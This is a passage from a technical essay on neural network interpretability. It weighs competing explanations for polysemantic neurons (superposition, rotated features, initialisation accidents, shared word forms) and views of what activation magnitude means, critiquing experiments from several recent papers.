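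In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI's researchers instead changed the training, forcing most of a model's weights to be zero so that each neuron has only a few connections. This restricts how a neuron's boundary can tilt. A neuron with 4,096 inputs can have a boundary tilted relative to every axis, but if only three of its weights are nonzero, the boundary is parallel to the other 4,093 axes. Changing those inputs therefore can't switch the neuron on or off, and three inputs are few enough to examine by hand.

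The researchers then pruned the model for each of several simple tasks, holding every discarded part at its average activation so it could no longer carry information. One task was to close a quoted string in Python code with a quotation mark that matches the opening one. Its circuit uses two MLP neurons. One detects a quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for double quotation marks and negative for single ones. An attention step then carries the result from the opening mark to the end of the string. More generally, the circuits often contained neurons that correspond to natural concepts, with a few connections that were easy to follow.

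A neuron can therefore represent a single feature if training prevents it from mixing several. This is little evidence about ordinary models, whose weights are mostly nonzero. Sparser weights also make a model less capable, though easier to interpret. That loss doesn't show that capable models need mixed neurons, because removing connections reduces what a network can compute and would probably make it less capable even if mixing were useless.

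In their post *Weight sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the researchers say they do not expect to train frontier models with sparse weights. They hope to build a fully interpretable model about as capable as GPT-3, and they have only preliminary results on using sparse models to explain an existing dense one.

Both lines of work concern neurons in MLP blocks, but a transformer also has attention layers and a residual stream. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, says MLPs are already fairly sparse and tractable but expects other tools to work better for the rest of the model. Nanda's worry, as Hindustan Times reports it, applies even inside the MLPs. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to something dangerous when it fires with, say, a neuron for socks, and a reader couldn't tell this from either neuron's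 label.

### When no word fits

Supporters of reading neurons as they are argue that a neuron's label may be poor because no word exists for what the neuron tracks. A comment on the Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* illustrates this with entropy, a measure of disorder in physics. Someone who has never heard of entropy might notice that a neuron responds more when a system gets warmer, and label it a temperature detector. When the neuron also responds to two gases mixing at constant temperature, the observer calls it polysemantic, although it tracks only entropy. *Polysemanticity is a misnomer* makes the same point with "tarouf", an Iranian concept that takes several words to describe in English.

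Zhang and colleagues go further by defining concepts as sets of inputs, so the set that activates a neuron is itself a concept. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic then depends on human vocabulary. Under this definition, every neuron has exactly one concept, even in a network with random weights. The definition is convenient for the mathematics, but it is a weak defence of reading neurons as features because any neuron would satisfy it.

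Barez and colleagues also allow for concepts that people cannot name, but they require a concept to be a distinct unit that recurs in different contexts. This suggests testing whether a proposed meaning predicts responses to new inputs, including near misses that a looser description would include. Someone who learns what entropy is, for instance, can predict how the neuron will respond to melting ice, which was not among the examples. The V shape does reasonably well on this test, but a small set of new examples is not enough, as the misleading held-out score for the "b" unit showed.

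Some neurons would be a harder challenge. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* recounts three cases from the image classifier ResNet50:

| Neuron | Responds strongly to |
|---|---|
| 1929 | lipstick, wild boars |
| 1506 | clock faces, tall ground-walking birds, combination locks |
| 696 | hedge mazes, toy-sized terriers |

Some of what activates neuron 1506 is easy to describe, because clock faces and combination locks both have a dial with marks around it. It is harder to find a description that also covers the birds without covering many other things. The fur of a small terrier and the hedges of a maze might share a texture, but this guess was made after seeing the images, and one can find something in common between any two photographs. The guess would be better supported if other surfaces with that texture also activated the neuron and smooth-haired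 terriers did not.

Language models have similar cases. *DUNE* (2026), which introduces a method for splitting neurons into subunits, describes a neuron with the automatic label "mathematical limits and infinity". It fires on a formula with a limit, but also on a restaurant name and a sentence about a no-fly list. Its subunits respond to sounds of distress, sports scores, measurements, definitions in computer code and copyright notices, among other things. Scores, measurements and copyright notices all contain numbers, but sounds of distress do not. Someone who defends reading neurons as they are could still say that the method would have returned separate groups even if the neuron had a single meaning.

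Models do have categories that differ from ours. When Zhang and colleagues compared nested groups of tokens in Gemma-2-2B, such as those beginning with "st" within those beginning with "s", only 0.8 percent of 58,104 pairs were nested the same way in the SAE units. They also looked at inputs that activated two units together. One such overlap contained forms of "add", "insert" and "delete", which clearly belong together although no everyday word covers them. Other overlaps seemed to mean nothing, even though the two units often fired together. SAE units are not neurons, but the same caution applies to neurons, since a pattern we have no word for may be an unfamiliar concept or no concept at all.

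An experiment that doesn't depend on words avoids part of this problem. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Julien Colin, Lore Goetschalckx and colleagues ran three psychophysics experiments with 560 participants. People saw images that activated a unit and had to match further images to them, which they could do without naming the pattern. They did better with units from a learned dictionary, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, than with individual neurons, especially in the deepest layers of the network. Lacking a word for a pattern cannot explain that difference, but people might also fail to see a pattern that the network uses consistently.

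We can also trace how different inputs activate the neuron. *PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) splits polysemantic neurons into purer features by identifying the circuit in earlier layers behind each one. If lipstick and wild boars activate neuron 1929 through the same earlier neurons, they probably share a visual property. If they activate it through separate circuits, a shared property is much less likely. But separate circuits alone cannot show whether a neuron's meanings grew out of one another, as in recursive generalization, or share the neuron only because the network was short of space. For example, "diy" and "do it yourself" mean the same thing but activate their neuron through different circuits, one for letters and the other for whole words.

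## Whether superposition is what mixes a neuron's responses

If a neuron responds to both dog noses and metal poles, the cause may be that its layer has more features than neurons, but other explanations predict the same observation. Black and colleagues were already careful in 2022 to call superposition a possible cause of some polysemantic neurons.

The cause of the mixing affects which tools researchers need. If features outnumber neurons, no change of axes can give each feature its own coordinate, so researchers need something like a sparse autoencoder. If the features merely lie at an angle to the neuron axes, a rotation is enough to separate them.

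### Two features at 45 degrees

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, a and b, whose directions are perpendicular but lie at 45 degrees to the neuron axes:

neuron 1 = (a − b)/√2

neuron 2 = (a + b)/√2

| a | b | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 3 | −1.41 | 2.83 |

Both neurons change whenever either feature changes, but the layer loses no information. Adding the two outputs and dividing by √2 gives a, and subtracting the first from the second and dividing by √2 gives b. The two directions stay perpendicular, so Shi and colleagues do not count a rotation like this as superposition.

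The example has limited generality because a ReLU neuron's output is never negative. If two vectors have no negative entries, any neuron active in both adds a positive amount to their dot product, so they are perpendicular only if they share no active neurons. Perpendicular features that can each occur alone therefore never share a ReLU neuron, unless the neuron has a constant baseline that a feature can lower. The rotation fits the residual stream or gated neurons better, since their values can be negative.

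Even when a ReLU layer has no more features than neurons, its features can share neurons if their directions overlap. For example, if neuron 1 = a + ½b and neuron 2 = ½a + b, each neuron mixes features a and b, but 4/3 of neuron 1 minus 2/3 of neuron 2 is exactly a.

### Three routes without superposition

Lawrence Chan, an interpretability researcher, describes three ways neurons can become polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, features don't line up with the neuron axes. The activation function creates pressure during training to align them, but Chan argues that this pressure is weak when two features are rare and mixing them causes errors only when both are active. If each feature is independently active on 1 percent of inputs, both are active on about one input in 10,000, and noise in training could outweigh the benefit of handling those inputs correctly.

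In informal experiments, Chan trained small networks to compute absolute values or pairwise "ands". The networks had enough neurons for a perfect solution that kept the features apart, but they usually got stuck at a small error. Much wider networks reached zero error but still mixed the features.

Multiplication shows how a useful computation can produce this kind of mixing. The product of x and y equals (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, which for 3 and 2 is 25/4 − 1/4 = 6. A ReLU layer can approximate each square with straight pieces, using some neurons that respond to x + y and others that respond to x − y. A researcher who varies x and y separately will find that every neuron responds to both, although the problem has only two dimensions. The natural features here could instead be x + y and x − y. Either way, there are no more features than neurons, and a single linear map can separate them. Chan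 doubts that this kind of computation explains neurons that respond to unrelated features.

Another possibility is that the network represents features nonlinearly. Suppose neuron 1 outputs the exclusive-or of a and b, and neuron 2 outputs a. Switching on b raises neuron 1 from 0 to 1 if a is off, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if a is on. Neuron 1 responds to both features, and b has no fixed direction. A researcher who tried to switch on b by adding a fixed vector would get opposite results depending on a. Since adding fixed vectors often works in language models, Chan suspects that nonlinear features account for a small part of their behaviour.

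The third route is composition without features, as when a network memorises arbitrary items. It could give each of 1,024 items a ten-digit binary number and have each of ten neurons represent one digit. Each neuron would then fire for 512 unrelated items, and its responses to them would not help predict its response to a new one.

This case is hard to distinguish from superposition. A hyperplane can cut any single corner off a ten-dimensional cube, so a later neuron could detect any one of the items. If each item counts as a feature, ten dimensions hold 1,024 features. Elhage and colleagues expected their toy model to approach a dense binary code like this one if it had more features and they were rare enough.

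### Sharing by design and by accident

A shortage of dimensions does not by itself determine which features share them. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis et al., 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it has to itself, between 0 and 1. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions in the layer. At the optimum, features share dimensions only if a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them.

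Suppose, for illustration, that giving a feature of importance v a capacity of c lowers the loss by v(3c − c²)/2. Additional capacity then lowers the loss at a rate of v(1.5 − c). Consider two features with importances 4 and 1 that must split one dimension. The rate for the first is still 2 when it has the whole dimension, while the rate for the second starts at only 1.5, so the loss is lowest when the first feature has the whole dimension. With importances of 2 and 1, the rates are equal at capacities of 5/6 and 1/6, so the loss is lowest when the features share the dimension in those proportions.

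The account predicts that mixed features have intermediate importance, since the most important features get their own dimensions and the least important get none. But capacity depends only on the lengths of the feature directions and the angles between them, not on where the neuron axes lie. In the rotation example, each feature has the maximum capacity of 1, yet both neurons are mixed. Scherlis and colleagues note that polysemanticity has other causes.

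As Shi and colleagues recount, Lecomte and colleagues found that a neuron can respond to several features even in models where every feature could have had its own direction. Random starting weights can put several features close to the same neuron, and noise or a penalty that favours sparsity can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this in simplified settings and also observed it in trained models. According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), their mathematics shows that such collisions can affect a constant fraction of features even when there are more neurons than features.

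A simple calculation shows why spare neurons help so slowly. Suppose each of 1,000 features settles on one neuron at random.

| Neurons | Features that share their neuron | Expected number of colliding pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63 percent | 500 |
| 10,000 | 9.5 percent | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1 percent | 5 |

The expected number of colliding pairs falls below one only at about 500,000 neurons. Real training is less random than this. If two features use only the same neuron and both raise its activation, later layers cannot tell them apart, so training should favor separating them. Features that push the neuron in opposite directions can share it more safely.

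### One word with two meanings

Some apparent mixing in language models may come from the words themselves. A neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about both loans and rivers may be responding to the word, even though it looks polysemantic. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tried to separate the two effects. They selected 407 nouns and verbs with at least two distinct meanings from SemCor, a collection of texts in which people had marked the sense of each word. In nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they compared the MLP activations at the target word between pairs of sentences. Each pair used either the same word or different words, with either the same meaning or different meanings.

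In every model, pairs that shared only a word had more similar activations than pairs that shared only a meaning. In the largest model, LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. Ait Hou and Hwa express the difference as a ratio:

R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − both different)

If the effects of word and meaning are additive, as the checks suggest, the word's share of the combined effect is (1 + R)/2. In GPT-2, R falls from 0.735 in the first layer to 0.290 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87 to 65 percent.

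Much of this overlap is present before any neuron acts, because the model receives the word first and then computes its meaning. R is 0.713 in GPT-2's token embeddings. It rises slightly in the first layer and is lower in every later one, so most layers reduce the overlap.

Roughly 57 percent of the input pairs that activated a supposedly polysemantic neuron had a word in common. This figure can easily mislead. All the inputs contained ambiguous words, so it does not estimate how many polysemantic neurons are really word detectors. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected a standard polysemanticity score for word forms, they reclassified an average of 10.4 percent of GPT-2's polysemantic neurons across layers, which they consider a conservative lower bound.

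They also looked for word detectors without using the sense labels. About 67 percent of the neurons they found failed to distinguish a word's senses, and only 0.1 percent distinguished them strongly. This check is less independent than it appears, because a neuron qualified only if it responded consistently in all sentences with the word, and that requirement already rules out most neurons that distinguish its senses.

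Sparse autoencoders did not remove the effect. Between 18 and 36 percent of the active autoencoder units for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M responded similarly to both senses of a word, and using four times as many units for GPT-2 hardly changed the share. One unit did not distinguish the senses of 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "kick". Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that it encodes word form, but these words have no form in common. The unit fires on 47.5 percent of all inputs, so it probably tracks something too general for the senses to matter.

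Given the study's results, some cases, mostly in early layers, no longer count as evidence for superposition. The results are still compatible with superposition, and word forms cannot explain why a neuron in an image classifier responds to both noses and poles.

### What polysemanticity scores measure

Every polysemanticity score depends on a decision about which inputs are unrelated. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is among the most active 30 percent for more than one class of text. In GPT-2, more than 60 percent of the most active neurons for positive film reviews in the IMDB dataset were also among the most active for negative ones, compared with the 30 percent expected by chance. But both classes are about films, so this measure would count a neuron that responds to any discussion of films as polysemantic.

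Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, use a more elaborate score for the image classifier ResNet-50. They collect the 50 image patches that activate a neuron most, represent them as vectors using CLIP, a model that links images and text, and sort them into two to five clusters. They then score how well separated the clusters are, how well they match the images' class labels, and how clearly a short description fits each cluster. They calibrate each score so that 0.5 means no better than chance, and multiply the three to get the index. A neuron at chance level on all three has an index of 0.125.

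Gupta and Kumar's comparison for cluster separation cannot work as described. They rotate all the patch vectors at random, but a rotation preserves the distances between them, so the clusters remain. The rotated data should score the same as the original, yet in the last group of layers this score separated real neurons from the comparison data perfectly. The other two comparisons, which shuffle labels or descriptions, do not have this problem.

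The index was higher in the last group of layers than in the one before it, which Gupta and Kumar interpret as polysemanticity emerging with depth. However, many neurons in the earlier group responded to textures such as fur, which occur in many classes, so their clusters would match class labels poorly regardless of how many features the neurons mixed. Replacing CLIP's text encoder also changed the description scores so much that the two versions had a correlation of only 0.21.

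Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, developed a score for how polysemantic a language model's neurons are. They take 1,000 excerpts from the top 1 percent of a neuron's activations, sort them into exactly five clusters and have a language model describe each cluster. A neuron scores as more polysemantic when the descriptions are less similar. Unlike Gupta and Kumar, they found no consistent trend in polysemanticity with depth.

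Kopf and colleagues tested the descriptions by measuring how well a neuron's activations distinguished text that matched a description from random text, with 0.5 being chance. In GPT-2 XL, the best of the five descriptions scored 0.85, and a single description from an earlier method scored 0.64. The five averaged 0.65, so much of the improvement comes from choosing the best of five.

Even a perfect score of this kind would measure only how varied a neuron's inputs are, not how many features the layer has or the angles between their directions. A high score is therefore compatible with every explanation considered so far. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2021 study by Bolukbasi and colleagues, which found coherent patterns among the top examples for random directions about as often as for trained neurons.

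### Interpretable units in random networks

Sparse autoencoders find many more interpretable units than a layer has dimensions, which seems to be more direct evidence. But *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that autoencoders can produce interpretable units even when the transformer has random weights.

A likely reason is that a transformer with random weights still gives every token its own vector, and these vectors overlap because there are far more tokens than dimensions. An autoencoder can separate some of them into units that fire for particular words. The labels of these units may be accurate, but they describe the input text rather than anything the network has learned.

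Interpretable units alone are therefore weak evidence that training created superposition. Interventions are more informative. When Templeton and colleagues changed units in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's behaviour changed in line with the units' labels, and a random network has no such behaviour to change. This shows that the model uses those directions, but not that it has more features than dimensions, because interventions would work just as well if the directions were perpendicular.

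In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) instead restricted the autoencoder. Shi and colleagues report that the restricted autoencoder, whose directions were kept close to their random starting values, still scored nearly as well as a fully trained one on several common evaluations. Barez and colleagues add that these methods can find interpretable features where there is no superposition. For example, an autoencoder could recover the two rotated features.

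### Telling the explanations apart

In their 2024 review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves adopted superposition as their working hypothesis but also discussed rotation and redundancy caused by training noise as alternatives. Two years later, Shi and colleagues concluded that nobody had measured how much each explanation contributes in a trained model. Barez and colleagues cite Lecomte's work as a reason not to infer superposition from polysemantic neurons.

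Superposition remains a reasonable assumption when choosing a method, because a method that can separate crowded features can often separate rotated ones too. It is a poor basis for estimating how many features a layer has. The explanations make different, testable predictions, although several explanations may apply to the same neuron.

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
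| Superposition | One decoder accurately recovers more features than the layer has neurons |
| Features off the neuron axes | One linear map separates all the features, and there are no more of them than neurons |
| Accidents of initialisation | Features that start on different neurons stay apart, while others share despite spare neurons |
| Nonlinear representation | Adding the same vector has opposite effects depending on which other features are present |
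| Shared word forms | The neuron stops responding when a synonym replaces the word |
| Recursive generalization, Cammarata's proposal | Saved versions of the model from during training show the neuron gaining related meanings one after another |

Another test would use photographs that contain both a dog and a metal pole. If the two features interfere, the classifier should make more mistakes on these photographs than on photographs of either alone. Unusual combinations may cause mistakes for other reasons, so the comparison should include pairs of objects that appear together just as rarely but whose features are perpendicular, since perpendicular features would not interfere even if they shared neurons.

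Researchers could also train the same network at several widths. If a shortage of neurons causes the mixing, it should largely disappear once there are enough neurons for all the features, whereas mixing caused by accidents should decline gradually, as in the calculation with 1,000 features. This test is clearest on artificial data with a known number of features. In a language model, a wider layer may represent features that a narrower one had dropped, so its neurons could stay just as mixed even if a shortage is the cause.

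## Which part of a neuron's range carries its meaning

Researchers usually label a neuron after looking at the inputs that activate it most. A neuron's pre-activation is proportional to the input's distance from the neuron's boundary, so these are also the inputs farthest from the boundary on the side where the neuron is active. If the neuron serves to separate inputs near the boundary, these examples are a poor guide to what it does.

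The size of an activation could mean at least three things. On the strength view, a larger activation means the input has more of a feature. On the range view, different concepts occupy different bands of the same neuron's activations. On the distance view, an output at or near zero means the input matches a learned pattern, and a larger output means a worse match.

### What the strongest examples leave out

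In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect comes from the images that activate it most strongly. They switched off the neurons of the image classifier ResNet-50 one at a time and recorded how the accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 images.

| Images included, strongest activations first | Share of the neuron's total effect |
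|---|---|
| 15 | 0.26 percent |
| 100 | 1.5 percent |
| 1,000 | 10 percent |
| 5,000 | 31 percent |
| 25,000 | 77 percent |

Each of the top 15 images has about nine times the average effect, so strong activations matter more. But 15 images are so few that a label based on them leaves out more than 99 percent of the neuron's total effect.

Neuron 136 in the last stage of the network responds most strongly to snowmobiles, skis and sleds, and less strongly to dog-like animals. Someone who saw only the top images would call it a snow neuron and miss the dogs. The pairing may not be arbitrary, since some dogs pull sleds. Neuron 140 is a milder example. It responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds of bird at different strengths.

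These neurons respond at every position in an image, and Oikarinen and Weng averaged those responses. A low average can therefore mean a weak response everywhere or a strong response to something small.

They instead describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts. The description of neuron 136 begins with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled, where each word stands for the probability that the concept is in the image. This keeps the strength view for each concept but gives up the single label. The sum also predicts activations on new images, so others can check it.

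La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, criticised *Network Dissection* and its successors for using only the top 0.5 percent of activations. They clustered each neuron's nonzero activations by size, looked for the combination of concepts that best fitted each cluster, and found that the labels changed with the activation range.

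In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which uses the same method, blocking a lower range changed a ResNet's predictions about as much as blocking the highest range. This shows that weaker activations affect the network's output, but each one may still matter less than a strong activation, because a lower range can contain far more activations.

Neuron labels in language models have the same problem. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used language models to split each neuron's description into several meanings, and found about five per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and slightly more than two in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. But it too started from the texts with the highest activations, so its count would not include meanings that appear only at moderate activation.

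Labels can also be a poor guide to which neurons to change. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), using GPT-4's labels to choose neurons worked no better than choosing at random on most tasks. Choosing neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words worked better, so the poor results were at least partly due to the labels.

### Different concepts in different bands

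*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) applies the range view to language models. The study tested Llama-3.2-3B and fine-tuned versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on film reviews, news, encyclopedia articles and short texts about emotions. As in Fereidouni et al., its "neurons" are entries of a layer's hidden state, not ReLU units with a boundary at zero.

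For each neuron, one class of text produced values that roughly followed a bell curve. Haider and colleagues define the class's band as everything within 2.5 standard deviations of its average, which covers about 99 percent of a true bell curve. They describe the overlap between classes as limited, but their figures for it vary greatly between models.

| Model and texts | Class pairs that overlap by less than 25 percent | Class pairs that overlap by more than 75 percent |
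|---|---|---|
| BERT, encyclopedia articles | 86 percent | 4 percent |
| BERT, news | 52 percent | 13 percent |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles | 67 percent | 9 percent |
| GPT-2, news | 23 percent | 24 percent |
| Llama, encyclopedia articles | 27 percent | 24 percent |
| Llama, news | 18 percent | 28 percent |
| Llama, emotions | 4 percent | 42 percent |

The bands are fairly distinct in BERT and much less distinct in Llama. Llama is the largest of these models and the only one not fine-tuned on the classification tasks, so fine-tuning may account for much of the separation. In GPT-2, the classes overlap heavily in the early layers and begin to separate around the fifth or sixth of its twelve layers.

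To test whether the bands matter, Haider and colleagues tried to make a model fail on one class without affecting the others. They chose the neurons with the largest average activations for that class, half of the layer in GPT-2 and 30 percent in Llama. They compared setting these neurons to zero on every input with setting each one to zero only when its value fell inside the class's band. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

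| Model and texts | Target class, whole neurons | Other classes, whole neurons | Target class, band only | Other classes, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, encyclopedia articles | 81.0 | 15.4 | 78.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-2, news | 87.1 | 15.5 | 84.9 | 6.3 |
| Llama, encyclopedia articles | 99.2 | 91.2 | 98.6 | 66.3 |
| Llama, news | 93.4 | 66.0 | 93.5 | 48.4 |

In GPT-2, removing the band did nearly all the intended damage and little other damage, at least for encyclopedia articles. In Llama, it also badly damaged most of the other classes, though less than removing whole neurons did.

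The width of the bands helps explain this. Suppose two classes have bell curves of equal width whose averages are one standard deviation apart. The first class's band then contains 93 percent of the second class's values. At two standard deviations it contains 69 percent, and the share doesn't fall below 1 percent until the averages are about five standard deviations apart.

Removing a band also changes fewer values than removing the whole neuron, which may explain some of its advantage. A good control would set the same number of values to zero in a different part of each neuron's range.

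I doubt these bands reveal much about neurons in particular. If two classes of text have different average vectors, their averages will differ along almost any direction, including a random one. Rotating the axes, as David Bau and colleagues did for image neurons, would show whether the bands are clearer along the original axes than along others.

The examples of what the bands contain are suggestive, but it is easy to read too much into them. For one Llama neuron, technology news near the middle of its band was about computer chips. Texts near the top mentioned subscription plans, and one near the bottom mentioned marathon runners. The language model that picked out these themes was given both the possible classes and each text's position in the band.

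Haider and colleagues also tried their method on sparse autoencoder units. With the larger of two autoencoders, switching units off completely lowered scores on the other classes by 17.5 points, and switching them off only within the band lowered those scores by 9.8. This fits the earlier evidence that a unit's activation strength helps distinguish concepts.

A network can use bands of a neuron's activation even though a single neuron in the next layer can't pick out a middle band. Suppose an activation z contributes to three competing scores, 0, z − 1 and 2z − 4. Each score is linear in z, but comparing them divides z into three bands, because the first is highest when z is below 1, the second when z is between 1 and 3, and the third when z is above 3.

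### A low output as a match

Alan Oursland defends the distance view. It starts from the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from the centre of a cloud of data, relative to how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. Being 2 units away is a lot if the cloud is narrow in that direction and very little if it is wide. For a point x and a cloud with centre μ and covariance matrix Σ, the distance is

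D = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Along one principal direction v of the cloud, with variance λ, this becomes

d = |v·(x − μ)| / √λ = |w·x + b|

where w = v/√λ and b = −v·μ/√λ. The expression inside the bars has the form of a neuron's pre-activation. For the neuron with weights 3 and 4 and bias −5, v is (0.6, 0.8) and the standard deviation √λ is 0.2. The boundary passes through the centre of the cloud, and the output of 20 at (3, 4) means that this point is 20 standard deviations away.

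A ReLU neuron measures this distance on one side only. *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles* (Oursland, 2026) therefore treats the neuron's whole off side as its prototype, the learned pattern that inputs can match. On this reading, the neuron for dog noses and metal poles measures how far an image is from images that show neither.

The algebra is correct, but it holds for any nonzero weights and any bias, including random ones, so it doesn't show that training puts boundaries through the centres of clusters. Researchers could test this by measuring whether some natural group of inputs has an average pre-activation near 0 and a standard deviation near 1.

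### Scaling, shifting and clipping

The three views make different predictions about what happens when someone changes all the activations in a layer.

| View | Multiply all activations by the same number | Add or subtract an amount | Cap the largest activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Little change, since relative strengths stay the same | Errors, since features seem stronger or weaker than they are | Errors when the network must tell strong from moderate |
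| Ranges | Errors, since values move into other bands | Errors, for the same reason | Errors for concepts in the top bands |
| Distance | Little change, since zero stays at zero | Errors, since matches are no longer at zero | Little change, since a poor match still looks poor |

Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, made all three changes to small networks with one hidden layer, trained on the MNIST digits. One version used ReLU and the other used the absolute value. He repeated each experiment 20 times and measured accuracy on the training images.

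| Change to the hidden layer | ReLU | Absolute value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3 percent | 100.0 percent |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 98.1 percent | 100.0 percent |
| Multiplied by 10 | 98.3 percent | 100.0 percent |
| Capped at 50 percent of the maximum | 98.1 percent | 99.6 percent |
| Capped at 10 percent of the maximum | 87.6 percent | 71.1 percent |
| Shifted down by 10 percent of the range | 96.6 percent | 86.3 percent |
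| Shifted up by 10 percent of the range | 96.3 percent | 81.4 percent |
| Shifted up by 25 percent of the range | 81.6 percent | 23.4 percent |

Oursland concludes that the networks rely on distance, because they tolerate scaling and mild capping but not shifting. But the scaling result can't support this view over the strength view. Multiplying every hidden activation by 10 multiplies its contribution to every digit's score by 10, so the same digit usually still has the highest score. Only the biases in the output layer can change which digit scores highest, and they matter most when the activations are very small. When the activations were reduced to 1 percent of their normal size, the ReLU network's accuracy fell to 75 percent.

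In this small network, scaling values to ten times their usual size didn't change the answers, which counts against the range view here. Scaling can matter much more in deeper networks because of the biases in later layers. Black and colleagues, for example, changed a network's classification from cougar to cheetah by scaling its activations.

Shifting doesn't distinguish the distance view from the strength view either. It turns some neurons on or off and artificially raises or lowers each digit's score, which would cause errors under both views.

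Capping is the most informative of the three changes. Capping activations at half their maximum hardly affects the ReLU network, but the maximum over tens of thousands of images may be an outlier that few activations come within half of. Capping them at 10 percent of the maximum raises the error rate from 1.7 to 12.4 percent. Multiplying them by 0.1 raises it only to 1.9 percent, so most of the increase under capping comes from losing the differences between larger activations. The network therefore uses those differences, although it can classify most digits correctly without them.

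(The paper calls the effects of scaling and mild capping statistically insignificant. But its table gives p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ for capping, even in the row with no cap at all, so the accuracies are a better guide.)

In a follow-up, *Neural Networks Learn Distance Metrics*, Oursland (2025) built networks with 128 hidden neurons in two designs. The first required the correct digit to have the largest output, while the second added a minus sign at the end so that the correct digit needed the smallest, which matches the distance view.

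| Final activation function | Correct digit needs the largest output | Correct digit needs the smallest output |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 56.3 percent | 96.5 percent |
| Absolute value | 96.0 percent | 92.3 percent |

The ReLU networks did far better with the smallest output, as Oursland expected, but the absolute-value networks did better with the largest. He accepts that this complicates his hypothesis.

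The ReLU failure may also have a simpler cause. Each output belongs to the wrong digit on about 90 percent of images, so in the first design, training mostly pushes it down. Once an output is zero for every image, its gradient is also zero and it can't recover. With the minus sign, training mostly pushes the outputs up, which protects them from getting stuck at zero regardless of what their size means.

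Oursland admits he can't refute the strength view, because there is no agreed definition of a strength feature. Some researchers mean the maximum activation, and others mean a range of values. In the 2026 paper he also grants that a network performs the same operations whether we call its output a confidence or a distance. An experiment on a trained network can therefore do little to decide between the two views, unless the distance view makes a more specific claim about where boundaries lie.

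The distance view has been useful for designing networks. The 2026 model learned digit prototypes by treating low outputs as matches, and a classifier trained on its outputs reached 93.4 percent accuracy, compared with 90.3 percent for a standard sparse autoencoder. Oursland warns that he ran few trials. The result also doesn't show that ordinary networks treat low outputs as matches, because this one was built to do so. All these experiments come from one researcher working with small networks and handwritten digits, so an independent test on a larger model would add a lot of evidence.

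The range view has broader support, because separate teams found different concepts at different activation levels in image networks. But those teams were not repeating Haider and colleagues' experiments on language models.

### Weak activations that mean nothing

One reason to ignore weak activations is that interference from other features can produce them. Suppose a neuron reads one feature in a space of 4,096 dimensions while 100 other features of similar strength are active. If their directions are random, the other features together typically shift the neuron's input by about 0.16 in either direction, compared with 1 from the feature it reads.

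With a threshold of 0.3, this false signal alone turns the neuron on for about 3 percent of inputs. If the real feature occurs in one input in 1,000, the neuron has about 27 weak, meaningless activations for every strong, correct one. The inputs that activate it most strongly would then give the right label, and a search for concepts in the lower range would find only noise.

La Rosa and colleagues found such activations, which they call "unspecialized" because no specific concept fits them. Interference would produce these, but a real pattern would also look unspecialized if nobody had marked it in the images, because their method can use only marked concepts.

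The distribution of a neuron's activations can help show whether a band of its range carries a concept. Interference from many features should produce one smooth hump around zero, whereas a concept with its own band may add a second hump. If the band does carry a concept, the inputs in it should also have something in common that predicts which new inputs will fall there.

Neither clue is conclusive, because interference can come mostly from one feature. In the pentagon, feature 2 alone always adds 0.309 to the reading of feature 1. A researcher would find a narrow band of weak activations that all share a clear property, even though the unit is meant to measure feature 1.

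Interventions can distinguish these cases better. If weak activations are only interference, blocking them should on average leave the network's answers as good as before or slightly better. If they carry information about dogs, blocking them should make the network worse at recognising dogs in particular. Oikarinen and Weng's totals can't show which is true, because they add up the sizes of helpful and harmful effects alike. But their method also records whether each effect was helpful, so the same measurements could be used to tell.

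Even this test can mislead if other neurons have learned to cancel the interference, because blocking the interference then leaves their correction unopposed and harms performance. For neuron 136, the weights that connect it to the final scores provide another check. If the neuron represents only snow and its responses to dogs are interference, we would not expect training to give it positive weights to the dog classes. If those weights are clearly positive, its weak responses to dogs probably help the network recognise them.
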